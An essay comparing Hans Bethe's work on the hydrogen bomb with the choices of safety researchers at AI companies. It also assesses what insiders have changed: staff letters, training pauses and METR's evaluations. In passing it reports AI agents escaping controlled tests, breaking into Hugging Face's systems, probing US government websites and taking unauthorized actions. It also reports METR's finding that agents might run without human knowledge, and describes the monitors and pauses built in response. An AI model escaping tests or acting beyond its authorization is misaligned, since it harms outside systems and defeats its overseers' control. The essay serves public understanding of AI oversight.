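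Sakharov's work on the bomb mattered more to his influence than Bethe's did to his, because a Soviet citizen had no lawful way to do what Pauling did. It still mattered after 1968, when he published an essay abroad on disarmament and intellectual freedom and the authorities barred him from secret work. The essay drew attention partly because he had built the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In February 1987, just back from internal exile, he argued at a Moscow conference that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts conditional on American limits to Star Wars, because such a defence would be easy to beat. Two weeks later Mikhail Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles. Others had given the same advice, so Sakharov may have been only one influence on the decision.

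### Did the insiders narrow the debate?

Some historians think the insiders' way of working did harm that a list of treaties leaves out. In *Containing science*, Paul Rubinson compares Pauling, who appealed to the public, with Bethe, Wiesner and others who worked within the government. He argues that officials questioned the loyalty of scientists who gave moral reasons, and countered those who gave technical reasons by promoting technical objections from scientists who favoured the weapons. Rubinson calls the result "the consistent defeat of scientists' dissent", and holds that the Cold War ended for reasons unrelated to the scientists. In *Redefining Science* (2016), he adds that many activist scientists responded by keeping to purely technical arguments, which left the grassroots movement of the 1980s to take up the moral case they had dropped.

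Bethe fits this description fairly well. In 1950 he wrote that the most important question about the hydrogen bomb was the moral one. His later arguments were technical. He was counting earthquakes in 1958 and arguing about decoys and costs in 1968 and 1984. The technical case for a test ban was also fragile in the way Rubinson describes. Teller's idea of hiding tests in underground cavities weakened it within a few months, but would not have weakened an argument that the weapons were wrong. Still, Bethe's moral campaign had not persuaded Truman, while his technical campaign against Sentinel did help persuade Congress. "Consistent defeat" is too strong for a period that produced the treaties of 1963 and 1972.

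Bridger credits the insiders with more, but notes that their generation worked within available channels and did not challenge political or military institutions. The Vietnam War exposed the weakness of this approach. George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, opposed the war but helped design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration, hoping it would reduce the fighting. Military leaders used it to intensify the fighting instead, and he resigned without public protest. By then many students saw such advisers as naive or complicit. When a few advisers publicly opposed Nixon's plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner, he abolished the whole advisory system.

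Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argued in a 2025 *Harvard Gazette* interview, "Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were", that the arms controllers represented weapons contractors and military research institutions and always asked for more research on better weapons. He said they also put much energy into portraying disarmament as utopian. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 2026, he applied this argument to Bethe and Garwin, accusing them of serving the missile defence system they criticised in public.

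Several people answered Wilson, including von Hippel and Garwin's son. Barton Bernstein, who wrote the 1989 history of the hydrogen bomb physicists with Galison, made the most detailed reply in *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026). He pointed out that Wilson had left out a warning in a 1965 report by PSAC's missile panel that deploying a defence might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage". He also noted that Garwin had written to every senator in July 1969 to oppose Safeguard, and had stated in the letter that he had contributed to its concepts. That letter makes it hard to accuse Garwin of hiding his work.

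Wilson's broader criticism is harder to dismiss. Bernstein himself suggested that the panel's 1965 advice, to keep designing and evaluating a system without deploying it, may have been an uneasy compromise that gave supporters of missile defence only part of what they wanted. Such a compromise keeps some research going on a weapon that the adviser would prefer nobody to build. Bethe had made the same kind of compromise over MIRV when he softened one objection to strengthen another. Historians cannot currently check much of the evidence about him because the government has closed his archived papers on national security grounds.

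## Do safety researchers in AI companies reason as Bethe did?

Bethe first explained his choice to a security board, two years after the bomb had worked. Several researchers who fear advanced AI have explained theirs in public while taking or holding a job at a company that builds it. Their main reason, which Bethe never had, is that their job is to make the technology less dangerous. They also repeat some of what he said about rivals and influence.

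### What the researchers have written

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, studying the danger that AI systems might take power from people. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, to help write the model spec, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and wrote that Anthropic itself might play an important part in causing the disaster. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and he did not think its medical and economic benefits justified the risk.

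In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

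The other colleague, Samuel Marks, leads another of Anthropic's safety teams. He wrote that AI companies carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible developers. He himself was there because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

People who publish their reasons have probably thought about them more than most. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Michael Nielsen (2023), a physicist who has worked on AI, describes meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. When he asked why they worked there, they said that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Carlsmith and Marks therefore show how a conscientious insider can reason, but not how insiders usually do.

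### Somebody else will build it

Carlsmith believes the only kind of argument that could justify trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it otherwise. Bethe's substitute would have been another American physicist, while the rival was the Soviet Union. For an AI company, the two are the same. If Anthropic stopped, the companies that went on building would be the ones it had been racing.

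Carlsmith applies the argument to the company but not to his own job. He claims to be especially well placed to do that job, so he avoids Bethe's difficulty of being both replaceable and useful.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024), a guide from the non-profit 80,000 Hours for people who want to reduce the dangers of AI, rejects the replaceability argument as an excuse for taking a harmful job. A company that offers you a post probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce, as it was at Los Alamos in 1950. The guide also argues that common sense gives you a strong moral reason not to do harmful work yourself, even if it would get done anyway. Bernard Williams wanted George, his reluctant chemist, to be free to think the same.

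If every company argues that the others will build superintelligence anyway, they may all build it though each would have preferred that nobody did. Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should therefore stop, acting as it would want everyone to act. He answers that some competitors intend to go ahead regardless, and that Anthropic's example would not change their minds. Acheson gave much the same answer in 1949 to the idea of persuading Stalin to disarm by example. Carlsmith would prefer an enforced agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

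Coxon asked researchers still at the companies whether they should put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions. Some have called for different conditions without leaving. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) lists co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories, and Marks signed too. Evidently an insider can believe in the race and still ask the government to slow it, but the letter did not commit anyone to stop work if the government refused.

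### Influence

Carlsmith writes that a leading AI company can be unusually effective at setting good industry practices, studying its most advanced models and publishing the results, showing the world evidence of danger, and supporting sensible regulation. He grants that many people who want to restrain AI would rather work from outside, since companies have strong incentives to resist restraint. He replies that most of these actions would help bring about restraint, and that a pause would only give people more time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make the systems safe.

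He distrusts any plan that depends on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He thinks a day may come when it should leave the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. He is more guarded than Bethe, who hoped to be a force for disarmament, and Bethe's failure to get even a two-week delay of the 1952 test justifies the caution.

The advisers at 80,000 Hours are even more doubtful about changing a company from within. They think an employee who takes the danger seriously can help a small company act responsibly, but that raising complaints often makes no difference and can backfire. They see the chance to influence a company's decisions as a bonus for someone who already has another good reason to work there.

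Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, describes a kind of influence that does not require winning arguments against a company's interests. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he says that an AI company can develop cheap safety measures that others might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. This would steer the industry without slowing it. Karnofsky is not a neutral source, since he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours discloses both facts in its guide.

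### What Bethe had that they lack, and the reverse

None of these researchers hopes to prove advanced AI impossible, as Bethe hoped to prove the hydrogen bomb impossible in 1950. Powerful systems already exist and improve every few months, so a proof that one design fails would reassure nobody for long. The nearest equivalent is to demonstrate that a model behaves dangerously. Such evidence could persuade rivals and governments, and a company can publish it, whereas the AEC would probably have kept Bethe's proof secret. But it would show only that a system is unsafe, and the company's engineers could use it to fix the system and continue developing it.

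They do not appeal to war either. Carlsmith mentions geopolitical pressure as one of the things that make superintelligence dangerous, not as something that gives him a duty to do the work.

Safety researchers' distinctive reasons are access and the nature of the job. 80,000 Hours says that a safety researcher inside a leading company may have stronger models, more computing power, better information and stronger collaborators than one outside. Carlsmith had written about AI development from a distance for years and also hoped to learn what his picture of it was missing, and Bethe thought much the same about weapons.

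The claim that the job reduces harm needs more support than its title. Carlsmith raises the main objection to his own job, which is that the worst danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions would not help. He answers that even an obedient system might do catastrophic harm by following badly chosen instructions, much as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. The wording of the instructions may also affect how reliably a system obeys, and it could make the system harder for power-hungry people to misuse. These answers are reasonable, but they only show that the work is one useful part of safety, and it leaves the problem he considers hardest to other people.

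One reader commented that the essay reads as a full justification for not taking the job, and that Carlsmith should instead work for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public voice. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same objections differently. The disagreement depends on what he could have achieved elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking about that.

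| Reason | Bethe | Carlsmith | Marks | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove it impossible | yes | | | |
| Country at war | yes | | | |
| Win the race | yes | | names it as the companies' reason | only if a company is unusually responsible |
| Somebody else would | of his own job | of the company, not of his own job | | rejects it |
| Influence from inside | yes | yes, with doubts | | a bonus |
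| The job reduces harm | | yes | yes | yes, for some jobs |
| Access and learning | as a basis for later advice | yes | | yes |

### Los Alamos in the AI debate

Writers on AI often invoke the Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer, but none seems to have drawn on Bethe's change of mind about the hydrogen bomb. Nielsen, who did research unrelated to weapons at Los Alamos in the 1990s, comes closest to the question it raises. Speaking to an audience full of AI workers before a showing of the film *Oppenheimer*, he compared people who build AI while fearing it to the participants in the Manhattan Project. He did not tell his listeners what to do, and said he was not yet confident which choices to recommend. He wanted them to understand how the physicists' thinking had developed before judging it.

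Nielsen also warned against justifying the Manhattan Project by what came later, such as the end of the war or the success of deterrence, because these reasons seem to have played little part in most participants' early thinking. The warning also applies to Bethe, who first spoke of disarmament as a motive in 1968. The reasoning of today's researchers is easier to check, since anyone can later compare what Carlsmith wrote in 2025 with what he did.

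The hydrogen bomb effort is a closer parallel to safety work at AI companies than the Manhattan Project is. Many of the wartime scientists feared Germany would get an atomic bomb first, and few had argued against building one. Bethe had publicly condemned the hydrogen bomb before he worked on it, and Carlsmith had long written about the catastrophe he thinks his employer might help cause.

Other writers use the physicists as examples to follow or avoid. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* praises the nuclear scientists who demanded limits on the bomb, including those in Chicago who produced the first chain reaction, and urges AI developers to do the same. Such demands did not lead to limits in 1950, but governments agreed to some in 1963, after years of public protest.

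Noema's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* likens Oppenheimer to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It says that Oppenheimer suffered for opposing the hydrogen bomb and for wanting to work with adversaries on controlling nuclear weapons, and that Altman also called for international cooperation in a speech to AI scientists in Beijing. The comparison is weak because Oppenheimer advised a government against building a weapon, while Altman runs a company that competes to build the technology. Oppenheimer also accepted the weapon's design in 1951, so he is an awkward model for anyone who wants insiders to maintain their opposition.

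In March 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI companies, published *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. The essay opens with the scene in the film where Oppenheimer tells Truman that he feels he has blood on his hands. Truman mocks him and says that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. If that is right, the builders are less guilty than they suppose, but they also have less claim to decide what happens next. Truman's argument fits AI badly, because a government took the atomic bomb from the scientists and decided how to use it, whereas an AI company builds a model, chooses when to release it and runs it for its customers.

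### A government project and competing companies

In 1950 there was only one American hydrogen bomb project, so a physicist who disliked how the AEC ran it could not join a more careful one. AI researchers can choose between companies, and Carlsmith felt more comfortable at Anthropic than he would have at some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety. Having a choice favours joining, but competition also reduces what an insider can achieve by persuading his employer. If Hubinger persuaded Anthropic to stop, other companies would continue, whereas the United States would have had no hydrogen bomb for the time being if the GAC had persuaded Truman.

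Competition has also given safety researchers places to work outside the AI companies. 80,000 Hours recommends government institutes in Washington and London, universities, and non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities. No such body existed for the hydrogen bomb, and anyone who wanted to examine the designs had to do it for Los Alamos. Today's researchers therefore need a stronger argument for joining an AI company than Bethe needed for joining the bomb project.

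But secrecy restricted Bethe more than it has restricted Hubinger, Marks and Carlsmith. The law could bar him from seeing even his own research. According to Garwin and Gottfried, the government classified one paper as soon as he and his co-authors submitted it, and they could not see it again. After the spring of 1950 he made no further public statement against the hydrogen bomb in those years. Hubinger and Marks said publicly, while working for their company, that its technology might kill everyone. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith arranged that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he could not write as much as he wanted.

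This freedom depends partly on the companies. According to 80,000 Hours, until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic once had secret agreements of this kind too, but has since dropped them. He still expects confidential information, social pressure and lack of time to limit what he publishes.

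Companies also lack the authority that Truman had. Bethe objected that a joint refusal would overrule elected representatives, but that objection is weaker here because no voters chose to have superintelligence built. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to expose everyone to such a danger. A joint refusal by AI researchers would override only a few companies' plans, so it is easier to defend than a physicists' strike would have been in 1950. It would still need to include researchers at several companies and in several countries to have much effect.

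### One bomb and many models

The first hydrogen bomb test had close to a yes-or-no outcome, and its success ended the hope of keeping the weapon out of the world. AI companies release a new model every few months. Safety researchers can study each one and apply what they learn to the next, so they get many chances to be useful, while Bethe had very few.

A long series of AI models makes it harder for a researcher to know when to leave. Bethe had clear moments for reconsidering, such as Truman's order and the breakthrough of 1951. An AI researcher may find each new model only slightly more worrying than the last, and stay through all of them. Jonathan Glover's example of bandits who each steal one bean from every bowl fits this work better than it fits the hydrogen bomb, because each employee can add a little to a danger that grows gradually. This is one reason 80,000 Hours advises people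 to keep asking whether they could leave, and to avoid depending on the job so much that they could not.

The series may also end suddenly. Carlsmith fears that once AI systems can overpower people, nobody will be able to learn from the worst failures by trial and error. On that view, practice on earlier models is valuable but may not carry over to the model that matters most.

Oppenheimer's rule of building a "technically sweet" device first and arguing about its use afterwards made some sense for a bomb, which does nothing until somebody sets it off. But an AI system can act before anyone has decided how to use it. Marks mentions that models from more than one developer recently hacked out of secure tests and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. AI insiders therefore cannot safely put off the argument until the system is built. However, people might be able to correct a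 system that disobeys them, so safety researchers have something to work on, whereas a hydrogen bomb that destroyed a city would have been working as its designers intended.

### Salaries and shares

Bethe could go back to his chair at Cornell whenever he liked. An AI company's staff usually depend on it for their salary and often own part of it. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach two trillion dollars. Employees who hold shares lose money if a safety warning seriously damages the company.

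This weakens the case for influence from inside, because the money may sway the researcher and outsiders cannot tell whether it has. Carlsmith acknowledges the risk, and planned to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or to see Anthropic's shares fall. He adds that people who own other AI stocks have a milder form of the same conflict. Coxon deliberately kept no financial stake in Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from talking up the company's value.

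Keeping shares in an AI company may also limit a researcher's influence after they leave. Bethe's later influence came from advising governments that trusted his judgement. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent testing bodies may hesitate to hire someone who still has such a stake.

Researchers face pressure from colleagues as well as from money. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Ben Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, stresses the effect of colleagues and recommends continually questioning one's own motives. The company of colleagues may have drawn Bethe in too, but he was a consultant who spent only part of the year at Los Alamos, so he was less exposed to this pressure than someone whose friends all work for the same firm. Carlsmith hopes to protect himself by staying in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, and by having published his main views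 before he joined.

### Safety work that improves the product

When Bethe showed that an instability would not ruin the first hydrogen device, he was helping it to explode. Marks's job is to make AI less dangerous, which looks like a decisive difference in his favour. Carlsmith's rough rule is that an employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm unless his own work counteracts it strongly enough. Unlike Bethe's technical work after 1951, a safety researcher's work need not advance what the organisation is already doing.

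Safety research sometimes speeds up AI development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The technique began as a way to control AI systems, but it also made them more useful, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has arguably sped up the whole field. Its advisers guess that much alignment research still reduces the danger on balance, but say that experts disagree sharply about which research has done so. Some critics think that nobody should do work that speeds up AI until there is a plan for making it safe.

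A small difference in how much a researcher speeds up AI can decide whether the work does more good than harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and that each extra year before superintelligence arrives would cut it by 2 percentage points, because people would have longer to prepare. A researcher's work cuts the chance by 0.01 points but also brings superintelligence one day closer. Losing that day raises the chance by about 0.005 points, so the work reduces the risk overall. If the work brings superintelligence two days closer, the lost time raises the chance by about 0.011 points, and the researcher should have stayed away.

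Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, and the value of delay is disputed. 80,000 Hours points out that computing power may keep growing while research slows, which would make later progress faster and leave less time to adapt. The value of safety research also depends on who learns the results. A safety method that rivals can copy may reduce the danger from every company, while one that only makes a single company's product more pleasant to use mostly helps that company sell it.

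## What have safety researchers inside AI companies changed?

Carlsmith and Marks work at Anthropic in the hope of making AI less dangerous. Whether that hope is reasonable depends partly on what earlier insiders achieved. The fullest early record comes from OpenAI, where safety researchers won a large promise from the company in 2023 and were resigning within a year.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

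In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control superintelligence and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that July. Safety researchers need computing power to train and test models, and they compete for it with the people who build products.

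OpenAI had promised the share of computing power over four years but set no schedule, so it could keep putting it off. Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people who knew the team, that it had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI published no figures that would confirm or refute this, but Leike's account of the shortage is consistent with theirs.

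Sutskever testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that he had written OpenAI's directors a long memorandum accusing Altman of a pattern of lying before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. After the dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever signed their letter too. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever and two other directors who had voted against him lost their seats. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the two directors, later said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes.

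The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, which no safety researcher has, but they still lost to the rest of the staff. Many of those employees were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company's survival.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. He told the New York Times that he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and that Altman had agreed, but that little had changed.

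Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. In May the news site Vox described the agreements. Altman apologised in public the next day, and OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements or take away their shares. No other case from this period has such a clear link between what an insider wanted and what the company did. But OpenAI changed its position only after Kokotajlo had left and a journalist had published the story.

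In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

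California later enacted part of what the signatories wanted. In September 2024 more than a hundred current and former AI company employees backed a state bill, SB 1047, that included whistleblower protections. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53. It protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It does not protect employees who go to a newspaper. Newsom's own panel of experts had also recommended protecting whistleblowers, so the signatories deserve only part of the credit.

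In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its non-profit parent had to stay in charge. A few weeks later OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had the power to challenge the plan in court. The former employees may have strengthened the officials' case.

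Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo stayed outside the companies and led the writing of *AI 2027*, a forecast of how a race to build superintelligence might end in disaster. Vice President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read it.

### A concession that Google withdrew

Google employees, most of them not safety researchers, won a larger concession in 2018. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. The head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract and, according to Gizmodo, mentioned the backlash. Google then published principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons.

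In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, asked its leaders to end military contracts. In August some of them told Time that they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The employees who protested in 2018 had changed the company's conduct for some years, but nothing obliged Google to keep the promise after the protest had faded and its rivals were seeking military work.

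### The staff letter of July 2026 and the training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic reported similar incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that these events prompted the open letter in which more than a thousand employees asked for ways to slow AI development.

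The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. Its signatories made their request to the American government and did not ask their employers to stop anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented beside his signature that no company or country was willing to stop alone.

Within weeks, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, each acting alone. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. One was a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether this was a "success story" and hoped that next time the companies would act before an incident. This is one of the few times an apparent insider has publicly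 suggested that staff had succeeded.

The claim is hard to accept in full. The break-ins gave the companies a reason to pause even without the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Amodei may have already wanted the pause he later ordered. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the letter.

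The letter may have helped indirectly. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A manager who knows that senior people at rival companies share the worry has less reason to fear that those companies will exploit a short delay.

OpenAI's monitoring tools now alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and trigger an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert within that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Safety staff probably contributed to both changes, but Nolan credits only the companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing"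 instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Releases and a withdrawn pledge

OpenAI did not slow down for long. Nolan writes that it told reporters it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after news of its pause. On 3 September it launched GPT-6 Astra. Bensinger and Seetharaman (2026) report in *Ten days that changed the course of AI* that the company admitted just before the launch that it was losing some of its ability to control and monitor its systems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was getting harder to understand exactly what models could do. Although he had signed the July letter, OpenAI released the model at once.

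Three weeks later OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after finding that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company planned to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. Neither OpenAI nor Condon attributed the second pause to staff pressure.

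In earlier years AI companies had sometimes held a model back before anything went wrong. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Amodei told Time in 2024 that Anthropic had finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because he feared setting off a race. Several of Anthropic's founders had done safety work at OpenAI before starting the company, so they did not need to persuade a manager to delay the release. The race began anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

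By September 2026, Anthropic had removed its written pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). The company still paused some training that summer, although it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Anthropic therefore showed more restraint in 2026 than its rules now required, but safety researchers who want another pause can no longer hold the company to that pledge.

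### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic a few days after the Astra launch. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he was right about Anthropic, convincing more of its employees of the danger would change little, because they were already convinced.

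Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher who had recently quit, told Bensinger and Seetharaman that there was "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them", and that companies could not find problems fast enough to fix them. His complaint was about speed, and one safety team cannot slow a whole company's training.

Coxon was 27 and little known outside the field, but his posts spread very widely. Amodei published a long essay on 12 September calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI made similar calls. Bensinger and Seetharaman treat the resignation as the turning point. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's posts and that the executives then added to it.

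Coxon probably affected the timing of these calls more than their content. Amodei had signed a request in July for ways to slow AI, and his company had already paused some training. In December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, gave another explanation, telling the chair of a British parliamentary committee that Amodei had made his September call because the industry's progress was accelerating. White added that Amodei had just published five principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a limit would meet much of what Coxon and the July signatories wanted, but White credited no employee with the idea.

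Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks made Coxon's warning harder to dismiss by endorsing much of it while keeping their jobs. A company cannot easily call a former employee ill-informed when its own head of alignment research has publicly agreed with him. Marks also reported that a company's more senior employees were more worried, which Coxon could not have shown by resigning.

The American government gave the July signatories less than they had asked for. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But Bensinger and Seetharaman and Condon report that he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The companies' employees had persuaded their chief executives, or at least agreed with them, but the request was addressed to the President.

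### Evaluators with inside access

*A Right to Warn* called for staff to be able to take their worries to an independent body. Since 2025 AI companies have been letting outside evaluators in, which partly serves the same purpose. The most important of these is the non-profit METR. It did its early work for AI companies under non-disclosure agreements and with limited access, and its staff publicly denied having an official oversight role.

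In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risks from its models. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The documents included a review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had no right to approve METR's conclusions. METR concluded, in the words of its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. According to the *Frontier Risk Report*, an Anthropic employee also started a separate review with an embedded evaluator. Such quiet initiatives by insiders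 are rarely recorded by anyone other than the company or the employee.

METR has used its freedom to disagree. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and its own research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

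Anthropic in effect responded by opening up further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that METR staff would have access like that of its own employees. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It cited a commitment it had made in September and voluntary pledges it had signed at the White House, but did not mention Coxon or METR's criticism in May. Six evaluators now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The article also reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

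On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. An employee who reached that view would normally have argued it in a meeting, and the public might never have known.

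The second result was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agreed.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on it. Some of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

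Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White replied on 4 December that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, and refused to give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The concern about speeding up rivals is reasonable, since a safety report could teach them how to automate their research. But Anthropic alone judges what would help them, and it also has an interest in hiding anything embarrassing.

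Anthropic believes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admitted pooled or government funding would be better. A paid evaluator who expects another contract has some of the same reasons for caution as an employee.

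### Why the record is so uneven

The evidence that insiders caused a change is much better in some of these cases than in others.

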